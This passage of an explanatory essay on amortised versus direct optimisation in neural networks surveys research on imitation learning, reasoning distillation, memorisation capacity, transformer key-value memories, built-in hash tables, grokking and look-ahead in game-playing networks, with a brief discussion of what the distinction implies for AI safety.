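Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, then lets that policy act and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action it would take there. DAgger adds these new examples to the old ones, retrains the policy on all of them, and repeats the process. Expert iteration with a growing dataset works the same way but adds a step that improves the expert.

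For DAgger the corresponding bound is uεT, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate on states that the learning policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the main term is 1 instead of 100. If recovering from a mistake takes up to five steps, u is 5 and the main term is also 5. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as 100, and the advantage disappears.

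In a kart-racing game on a track with open edges, the DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the human driver's laps were all similar.

The εT² bound is a worst case, and it depends on how training measures errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed plain imitation trained with log loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly, and that the policy uses the same weights at every step. Mistakes still lead to new states, but the bound on lost reward then grows only in proportion to T, and if the total possible reward is fixed, it does not grow with T at all. In their tests on a simulated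 walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

### Turning long reasoning into short answers

Language model developers do something similar when they distil long reasoning into shorter answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and distillation trains a student model to reach the same answers with fewer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the long-reasoning policy as one that "explores and verifies" and the distilled policy as one that "executes quickly".

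A language model's state includes the text it has already written, so a student trained only on its teacher's text has the same problem as the Mario player. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case error that grows with the square of the text's length. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that one form of this method, which keeps the data from round to round, is exactly DAgger's training step. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have used on-policy distillation.

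The remedy depends on the teacher giving good advice in the student's states. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher that solves problems well on its own can still give unreliable guidance when it has to continue a student's unfinished attempt. It proposes training the teacher on such attempts first.

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested how much reasoning a model can learn to skip. They used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, as teacher and student. The teacher saw each problem and some or all of the reasoning it had written earlier. The student saw only the problem, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

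On school mathematics problems, the teacher scored 94% with about 2,300 tokens per answer. A student trained to skip all of the reasoning scored about 92%, up from 86% before training, with nearly 300 tokens per answer. That still leaves room for written working, so the student's answers are shorter but not quite fast responses.

Graph colouring was a harder test. The model had to assign colours to the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. All the training graphs needed three or four colours. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the teacher and by two students that skipped all the reasoning. One student learned from the teacher's written solutions, and the other trained on its own output. Both had trained only on graphs and answered the graph problems in about 70 to 115 tokens.

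| | New graphs, 3–4 colours | Random graphs, 6 colours | Differently built graphs, 6 colours | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with reasoning | 92 | 45 | 62 | 94 |
| Student trained on written solutions | 89 | 11 | 26 | 0 |
| Student trained on its own output | 12 | 11 | 11 | 87 |

The student trained on written solutions did nearly as well as the teacher on new graphs of the familiar kind, so it had learned more than the solutions to its training problems. With six colours it fell much further behind. The other student kept its mathematical ability but never learned to colour graphs without reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully absorb the reasoning for this task. That may be too broad, since the 89% suggests that one kind of training made direct answers work, but only for graphs like those in the training data.

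Keeping some written reasoning changed the result. A student trained on its own output learned to skip 70% of the reasoning. It solved 80% of one six-colour set and 88% of the other, well above the teacher, with about half as many tokens.

Distillation can also fail to carry over to new problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, re-examined a method in which the teacher is a copy of the model that also sees a successful solution and error messages. Trained this way, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 23 percentage points on the programming problems in its training set but lost 2.5 on problems it had not seen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, reached a similar score on the training problems and gained 3.7 points on the new ones. A smaller amortisation gap on the training problems is therefore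 weak evidence of better answers to new problems.

### Behaviour away from the training data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the distinction to AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written before AI companies began releasing reasoning models. Millidge argues that people who worry about powerful AI often picture a direct optimiser, which computes the best action for its goal each time it acts. Most machine learning produces amortised systems instead, which generalise from behaviour that worked in training.

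Millidge predicts that direct optimisers and amortised systems will behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can act in ways that differ "arbitrarily" from anything it did before, because it chooses based on the goal and the options, not its past choices. An amortised system's behaviour depends on how well its function generalises. Millidge expects such a system to act much as it has before when it is out of distribution, and thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely.

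If so, direct optimisers and amortised systems need different safety work. A direct optimiser's safety depends almost entirely on specifying the right goal, while an amortised system's safety also depends on its training data. More computing power may even make an amortised system safer, provided that the data contains little dangerous behaviour and the system models it accurately.

The examples in this section support part of the prediction. The stuck Mario player kept following habits from training when it needed a new action, while a planner could have worked out how to get free. But "close to past behaviour" can mean several things. The square-root line applies the same rule to 100 as to 4, yet its answer of 25 is far outside its training answers, which ranged from 1 to 3. On the mathematics problems, the student trained on written graph solutions wrote until it reached a limit of about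 32,000 tokens, although its training answers were short. An amortised system can therefore do something quite new without searching, because its function generalises badly.

Millidge also expects future systems to be hybrids that are mostly amortised. The post describes a language model's written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation. It adds that training might produce a search process inside a network, but that a powerful one is difficult to build because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps.

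### Why "cached" can mislead

Amortised training need not leave separate records that a system could look up one at a time, although Yudkowsky and Gillen both describe quick answers as "cached", which suggests such records. The policy in the kart-racing game calculated a steering angle by multiplying 1,425 colour values from the screen by learned weights and adding a constant. It had learned from about 15,000 examples by the time it stopped falling off the track. Every example had influenced the same weights, and no part of the policy corresponded to any one example.

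Deleting an entry from a hash map affects only that key. The fitted line has no separate answer for 4 that could be deleted in this way. Removing the square root of 4 from the three solved cases and refitting the line gives ŷ(x) = 0.75 + 0.25x, which also changes the answer for 6.25 from 2.39 to 2.31.

The word "lookup" is accurate about the timing, since most of the work happens before the question arrives. It may also be accurate about particular answers in a large network, which has enough weights to reproduce some training examples exactly. The models that improved only on their training problems may have learned this way.

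## Stored answers inside a network and how an input reaches them

Neural networks can store individual answers, sometimes in large numbers. The first two steps of the table-lookup argument are the stronger claims that a fast response is a stored answer and that the lookup key matches only what training stored. Researchers have measured how much networks store and, in a few cases, traced how an input reaches the stored answers.

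### How much a network can store

The best-known demonstration used labels that no rule could predict. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned a class to each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". An ordinary image classifier learned all 50,000 random labels but classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, which is chance. The same design classified more than 80% of new pictures correctly after training on the true labels.

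A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the network had stored roughly 166,000 bits. It had about 1.6 million weights, so it stored only about a tenth of a bit per weight. The experiment shows that a network can serve as a table when the labels are random and can only be memorized. It doesn't show that the network does so with true labels, and a table of the training pictures could not have classified the new ones.

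Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for the point at which a language model is full. They measured storage by compression:

stored bits = (bits needed to write down the data without the model) − (bits needed with the model's help)

Eight coin flips, for example, take 8 bits to write down. If a model gives the actual sequence a probability of 1/4, the sequence can be written with the model in log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the model has stored the other 6. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens, where there was nothing to learn except the strings, and added data until the total number of stored bits stopped rising. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is any number that training adjusts, such as a weight). A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits. Doubling the computer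 memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 stored bits per parameter.

Estimates of bits stored per parameter vary with the data and the training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated 2 for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-label test with small language-model-style networks and measured 0.78, although it describes its totals as amounts achieved, not upper limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4.

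Even by the higher figures, a language model can't store its whole training text, which rules out one version of the first step. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.05% of the text. This calculation extrapolates from much smaller models, and text compresses well, but neither comes close to making up a 2,000-fold difference. Facts take much less room, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

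A model can also store rules in the same weights. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, separated the two with an invented language. It had 60 words in six categories of ten, and every sentence had six words, one from each category, in one of two permitted orders. They counted the bits a model needed per sentence:

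- with no knowledge of the language, 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits;
- with perfect knowledge of the grammar but no memory of particular sentences, log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.9 bits.

If a model encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.9 bits, it must have stored something about that sentence. Early in training, the number of bits per sentence fell towards 20.9 for both training and unseen sentences. Much later, the two larger models went below 20.9 bits on training sentences, and their number for unseen sentences rose again. These models therefore learned the rule first, then stored examples and followed the rule less well.

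Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against Morris and colleagues, who found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then learn general patterns. The two results may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues followed single models through up to a million training steps on one small dataset.

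### Two boards that differ in one pawn

A hash table uses a hash function to convert each input into the address of its entry. An ordinary hash function scatters similar inputs, which spreads the entries evenly over the table. Chess programs typically assign a random 64-bit number to each combination of piece and square, and combine the numbers for all the pieces on the board. Moving one pawn changes about half of the 64 bits, so two nearly identical boards have unrelated addresses.

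Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White wins at once by moving the rook to d8, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. Call this board A, and suppose that it is the only board a system has stored, with the answer "rook to d8 is checkmate". Two other boards each differ from A by one pawn:

- Board B has White's a-pawn on a3 instead of a2. The rook still gives checkmate.
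- Board C has Black's h-pawn on h6 instead of h7. The king can now escape to h7, so the same move is only a check.

Three ways of matching treat these boards differently:

| Way of matching | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Miss | Miss |
| Nearest stored board, counting squares that differ | "Checkmate" (right) | "Checkmate" (wrong) |
| Learned features | "Checkmate" (right) | Not a match for A (right) |

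B and C both differ from A on two squares, so counting squares can't show which pawn matters. The system in the last row compares two features: whether the rook can safely reach the back rank, and whether the king has an escape square. A and B match on both, while C differs on the second. Training can produce such features because it rewards a network for treating boards alike when they need the same answer. It can also produce bad features. For example, a network that had learned to ignore Black's h-pawn would give A's answer on board C, with no sign of a miss.

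With learned features, one stored answer can serve many states that never appeared in training, so the strict form of the second step fails. Whether the answer is right for a new state depends on the features, much as the accuracy of nearest-neighbour lookup in episodic control depends on its keys.

Wang and colleagues also examined inputs that lay between the stored ones. In a second invented language, a word of type M always came before a word of type N, and P always came before Q. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the researchers could create artificial words by blending the average list for M words with the average list for P words. These blends matched no training example. Early in training, the model predicted N for blends closer to M and Q for blends closer to P, with a smooth change in between.

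After far longer training, this pattern disappeared in the largest model. Even the average M no longer led to N, although the model still usually gave the right type after real M words. Heavy memorisation had made the model behave more like an exact-match table.

### On-off patterns as hash codes

Networks can also be compared to hashing in how they divide up their possible inputs. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise, a rule written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For each input, every unit is either on or off, and writing 1 for on and 0 for off gives the input a binary code.

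A tiny network with one input x and two units shows what the code determines:

- h₁ = max(0, x − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 3)
- output y = 2h₁ − 3h₂

When x is below 1, both units are off, so the code is 00 and y = 0. Between 1 and 3, the code is 10 and y = 2(x − 1). Above 3, the code is 11 and y = 7 − x. Each code covers a *linear region*, a set of inputs for which the network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs 2 and 2.5 have the same code but produce outputs of 2 and 3, because the code selects only the formula and the output also depends on the input.

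*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) studies these codes in image classifiers, mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It first measures how often images share a code. If n images fall into m regions, the redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, so ten images in eight regions give 0.2. In most of the trained networks the ratio was close to zero, so nearly every training image had its own code.

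Even an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own code, so unique codes aren't evidence that a network has stored anything, such as a table with one entry per image. They can arise because there are so many regions.

The more informative test was whether similar images have similar codes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, measure the similarity of codes with the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. He and colleagues gave each image the label of the training images with the nearest codes. Across five network designs, this label was correct for 98.6% to 99.5% of MNIST images. With the hash function of an ordinary hash map, the nearest code would not help predict the label. The "hash" in the title of He and colleagues' paper refers to the kind of code that image search programs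 use to find similar pictures.

The codes also changed from layer to layer. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, nearly every image had its own first-layer code, but these codes predicted the image's class poorly. In later layers, more images shared a code, and the codes predicted the class better. He and colleagues suggest that this gradual merging helps the network generalise.

Networks trained on MNIST had a redundancy ratio above 0.8 when given random inputs instead of digits. At that rate, 10,000 random inputs would share fewer than 2,000 codes. One proposed explanation is that training divides the area around the data into small regions and leaves distant regions large. Those distant regions still have formulas, so the network can compute an output for any input that falls in them.

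### Keys and values in language models

Language models contain a structure that looks even more like a table. Most are *transformers*, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer can be written as a sum over pairs of keys and values:

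FF(x) = max(0, x · k₁) v₁ + max(0, x · k₂) v₂ + … + max(0, x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each key kᵢ is a list of the same length, and the product x · kᵢ is large when x contains the pattern that the key detects. Each value vᵢ raises the scores of some next words and lowers others. The layer adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match x better.

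Geva and colleagues examined a transformer with 16 layers and 4,096 such pairs, or "memories", in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For instance, a key in an early layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in a later layer responded to unfinished time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7". Early layers mostly detected particular words, and later layers mostly detected topics and meanings. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these memories are nearly as easy to interpret as features that researchers extract by training a separate network.

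The keys support the idea of stored patterns, but the layer uses many entries at once rather than retrieving one. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's memories, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory.

For example, suppose the text is "She stayed for a" and two memories match it equally well. One gives "while" 5 points and "month" 4, and the other gives "week" 5 points and "month" 4. The layer adds the points, which gives "month" 8 and the other two words 5 each, so it predicts "month", which neither memory ranked first.

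Geva and colleagues did find cases closer to plain retrieval. When a layer predicted the same word as at least one of its memories, that word was very common, such as "the" or "of", 60% of the time, and the text so far was often shorter than five tokens. They suggest that individual memories may "cache" very common patterns. Even then, the layer's output only contributes to the final answer, because later layers continue to adjust the prediction.

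*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* takes the comparison further, back to the training data. This 2022 paper shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, can be rewritten in terms of its training examples. At each step, training changes the weights by an amount that depends on the layer's input xₜ and a correction eₜ. Adding up all the steps gives

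output(x) = W₀x + (x₁ · x) e₁ + (x₂ · x) e₂ + … + (x_T · x) e_T

where W₀ holds the weights before training. The training inputs act as keys and the corrections as values. This is probably the most exact sense in which a network "looks up" its training data, but every training example with any overlap contributes to the output. With stored inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), corrections of 2 and −1, and W₀ = 0, the new input (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. That number appears nowhere among the corrections.

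### A table for last digits

Some circuits contain something like a small table, whose entries the network combines with other results. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced how the model completes "36 + 59 =" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from features that are easier to interpret, then checked their account by altering features in the original.

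The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other included a feature that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and made sums ending in 5 more likely. Together the paths gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The second path needs very few entries. Write the two numbers as 10a + b and 10c + d, where each letter is a digit. Their sum is

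10(a + c) + (b + d)

The sum of two numbers 10a + b and 10c + d, where each letter is a digit, is 10(a + c) + (b + d). The first part is a multiple of ten, so the last digit of the sum depends only on b and d. A table of last digits therefore needs 10 × 10 = 100 entries, one for each pair of b and d. The numbers from 00 to 99 give 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sums, so each entry covers 100 sums, one for every choice of a and c. For example, the entry for 6 and 9 gives the last digit of 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 86 + 9.

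The model also used this entry when the prompt didn't ask for a sum. In one example, it had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active as the model predicted it.

This circuit fits part of the first step, because the model seems to have stored that 6 and 9 give a 5. But that is only one digit of the answer, and the model still has to estimate the size of the sum and combine the two results. It can therefore give a correct fast response for a pair of numbers that never occurred together in training and has no stored entry. The evidence comes from one model and a handful of prompts, and the researchers reported that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

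### Hash tables built into language models

Developers have since added actual hash tables to language models. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced one such design, Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers waste computation recognising familiar phrases when a table could supply the information directly. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, the early layers of one model first represented a country, then a royal title, and only by layer 6 the particular person.

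At each token, Engram works as follows:

1. It converts tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters to a single form, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. After "Princess of Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", if each word is one token.
3. It runs each key through eight hash functions, each of which picks a row in its own table.
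4. It joins the 16 rows together and adds the result, scaled by a gate, to the model's representation of the text.

The rows start without useful content, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

Engram doesn't store the keys beside the rows, so it can't check whether it has found the right entry. If "act" and "cat" shared an address, as in the letter-sum example, looking up "act" would return the row for "cat" instead of reporting a miss. If both keys occur in training, training adjusts the same row for both, and the result is a compromise between them. A key that never occurred in training still gets a row, which contains whatever values training on other keys produced.

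Two features of the design limit the damage. The first is the use of several hash functions, because keys that collide in one table rarely collide in the others. If each table had 1,000 rows and the functions were independent, two given keys would share all eight rows with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. The second is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the retrieved material:

α = σ(h · k / √d), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

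Here h represents the text so far, k is computed from the retrieved rows, both are rescaled to a standard size, and d is their dimension. A score of 3 lets through 95% of the material, and a score of −3 lets through 5%. The gate therefore does part of the job of a key comparison, but its result is graded, and it measures how well the material suits the context rather than whether the key is correct.

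Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each and the same amount of computation per token. One used 5.7 billion of its parameters for Engram tables. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 60.4%, and the other model scored 57.4%. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the scores were 55.9% and 50.9%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, the model with Engram tables scored only 0.2 points higher.

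The larger gain in reasoning seems odd for a table of phrases. The researchers attribute it to the early layers, which no longer have to recognise phrases step by step. The fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the other model. In separate tests, performance was best when the table had 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle at any one token, and it declined as the table took more from the rest of the network.

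Hash tables of this kind are now in released models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, report that DeepSeek's tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the model. Setting them to zero lowered the model's PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52. The answers remained well formed, but the facts were wrong. This large loss is compatible with the small gain Cheng and colleagues measured. A model trained with a table can store facts there that its other weights would otherwise hold, so removing the table afterwards shows where the facts are stored but not how many the table added.

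Chen and colleagues also recorded the gate's value as the model read "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" It was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. When the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number, it answered Ellen Gilchrist.

The gate also varied for the same key. The rows for "a good" had a much stronger effect in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason", although the table returned the same rows both times. So even with a literal hash table, the model's response depends on more than the rows it retrieves.

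### Keys that training left out

The clearest test of the second step is to teach a model part of a table and ask it for the rest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* using adapters, small additions that developers train while the model's own weights stay fixed. Their simplest adapter learns one list of numbers per layer and adds that same list to the model's internal state for every input.

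The task was to reply with a word determined by the first letter of the input. The 26 words were unrelated to the letters, so knowing the words for some letters didn't help with the others. The researchers trained adapters for four small language models on eight examples, each beginning with a different letter. The models gave the right word for 28% of new inputs that began with those eight letters and 0.1% of inputs that began with the other 18. With a larger and more flexible type of adapter, the figures were 48% for the eight trained letters and 0% for the rest.

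For this task, the second step holds almost perfectly. By contrast, on tasks such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input, the simple adapter improved 59% to 68% as much with eight examples as with 80, measured only on inputs it had not seen. The models could already write French and copy words, so the adapter only had to bring out that ability. What a model can do beyond its training examples therefore depends on whether a rule or an existing ability connects them to the new input, and an arbitrary table provides no such connection.

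The simple adapter could hold about 200 entries. It answered 99 correctly when given 100 to store and 205 when given 250, but only 115 when given 500, so overfilling the table damaged entries that would otherwise have fitted. The larger adapter still answered 95% of the 500 correctly.

Gröger and colleagues then separated the act of looking up an entry from the entries themselves. They trained 24 adapters on different tables with the same 50 keys and averaged them, which cancelled most of the individual entries and kept what the adapters had in common. With this average in place, they trained a second addition to hold the entries of a new table. They tested the two parts on ten models, in different combinations:

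- With only the entries, the models wrote ordinary text and ignored the table.
- With both parts, they returned entries from whichever table the researchers had supplied, even if it was the wrong one for the question.
- With only the lookup operation, they invented an entry in 98% of their answers.

These models had learned to answer in the form of a table entry, and they did so even with no table to read, whereas an empty hash map would report a miss. Nobody had trained them to report a missing entry, so the result shows only their default behavior and leaves open what training could teach them.

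## Working out new answers in a single forward pass

Unlike those arbitrary tables, most questions have answers that follow a rule, and a network that has learned the rule could compute an answer it never stored. Researchers have watched small networks switch from storing answers to computing them and have found signs of planning inside networks that play games.

### Grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained thousands of times on 30% of them, about 3,830.

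The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, much as a table of 3,830 entries would. After about 10,000 rounds of training on the same sums, its accuracy on the others rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

By then the network was adding by rotation. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it adds two angles A and B with the standard identities:

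- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For A = 270° and B = 150°, cos A is 0, sin A is −1, cos B is −0.87 and sin B is 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(60° − 30° × c). The right answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87.

That lead is small, and it would be far smaller on a 113-hour clock. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles, each with a different angle per hour, and adds up the scores. Suppose a second circle uses 150° per hour. The right answer, 2, again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87, so their totals drop to 0. The next-highest totals are now 1, for 12 and 4, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

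Part of this is still a lookup. The network looks up each number's place on the circles in a table with one row per number, then computes the rest, so 113 rows are enough for 12,769 sums. However, the test did not include new numbers. Each number appeared in about 68 of the training sums, and the network would have had no useful row for a number that never appeared in training.

### How the researchers detected the change

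Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights followed regular waves at five main frequencies, one for each circle. When they then removed any one of these frequencies from the network's output, the loss, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, rose greatly. It fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

This gave them a way to look back through training. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should survive this fairly well, while computed ones should not. They also measured how well the network did with the five frequencies alone. The results divided training into three phases:

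1. Up to round 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From round 1,400 to 9,400, it came to depend on them more and more, although its results on both training and test sums hardly changed.
3. From round 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums shot up.

The procedure had therefore formed well before it was visible in the network's answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution acts as noise that hides the general one until late in training. A network that answers new inputs poorly may therefore still have learned a general procedure alongside its stored answers.

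The change depended on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Without it or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorising requires larger weights for every extra sum, while the procedure requires weights of the same size however many sums it covers, so with enough data weight decay favours the procedure. The researchers also predicted and found the reverse change, in which networks that had grokked went back to memorising when training continued on a much smaller set of sums.

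Networks do not always memorise before they learn a rule. Wang and colleagues trained language models on an invented grammar, and the models learned the rule first and memorised sentences later. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on enough sums, the networks improved on training and test sums at the same time.

Later work has found related procedures elsewhere. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network can turn modular multiplication into addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, every number except 7 is a power of 3, with 4 = 3⁴ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 4 by 5 therefore means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps on this clock, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 more than two full turns. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular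 Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers given as pictures. But as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers chose to study modular addition partly because it has one neat solution, which chess lacks. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines tree search with a policy network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone, which has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess without any search.

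"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses positions that call for thinking ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, it keeps about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless you see the rook move.

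The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates it in each of its 15 layers. The researchers ran the network once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked. They then copied the numbers for one square, in one layer, from the second run into the first. If this makes the network's answer worse, the answer depended on the numbers they replaced.

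In layer 10, the square where the *third* move lands (h4 in the example) mattered far more than most. Overwriting it reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's square, overwriting the most sensitive of the other 61 squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. One component in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Zeroing it did more damage than zeroing the component's other 4,095 connections together. A simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers could also tell where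 the third move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

The interventions show that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. They don't show how it obtains that information, or that it compares several lines of play, as search would require. The puzzles were also unusual by design, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions.

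Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found effects from the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, neither of which the network clearly favored. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other. A network that compared the two lines would behave this way, but Cruz says the evidence cannot separate true planning from "sophisticated pattern matching". Either would be a problem for the strict table-lookup view, because even the patterns would have to apply to positions the network had not stored. The result could fit a looser view, that the network stores and combines many small patterns.

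### Answers that the network finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was the winning one, but the final output was a different move. The network showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found on these puzzles too.

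The late layers seem to favour safe moves. In one set, 57% of the puzzles where the network dropped the solution involved giving up a piece, compared with 26% of the puzzles it solved. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting the numbers in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 puzzles where it had previously dropped the solution. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions but lost 129.

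A general preference for safety is probably useful in most games, but here it outweighed a correct calculation in positions where safety was the wrong choice. A network that gives a wrong fast response in a new state may therefore have worked out the right answer and then overridden it. The table-lookup argument wrongly assumes that such a response shows the network had no answer.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

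In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of network called a DRC, which learns the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game's rules.

A DRC runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives nine layers in sequence, and it keeps a memory from one move to the next, so it is not quite a single-pass system. It does all of this inside the network, without written reasoning or outside search.

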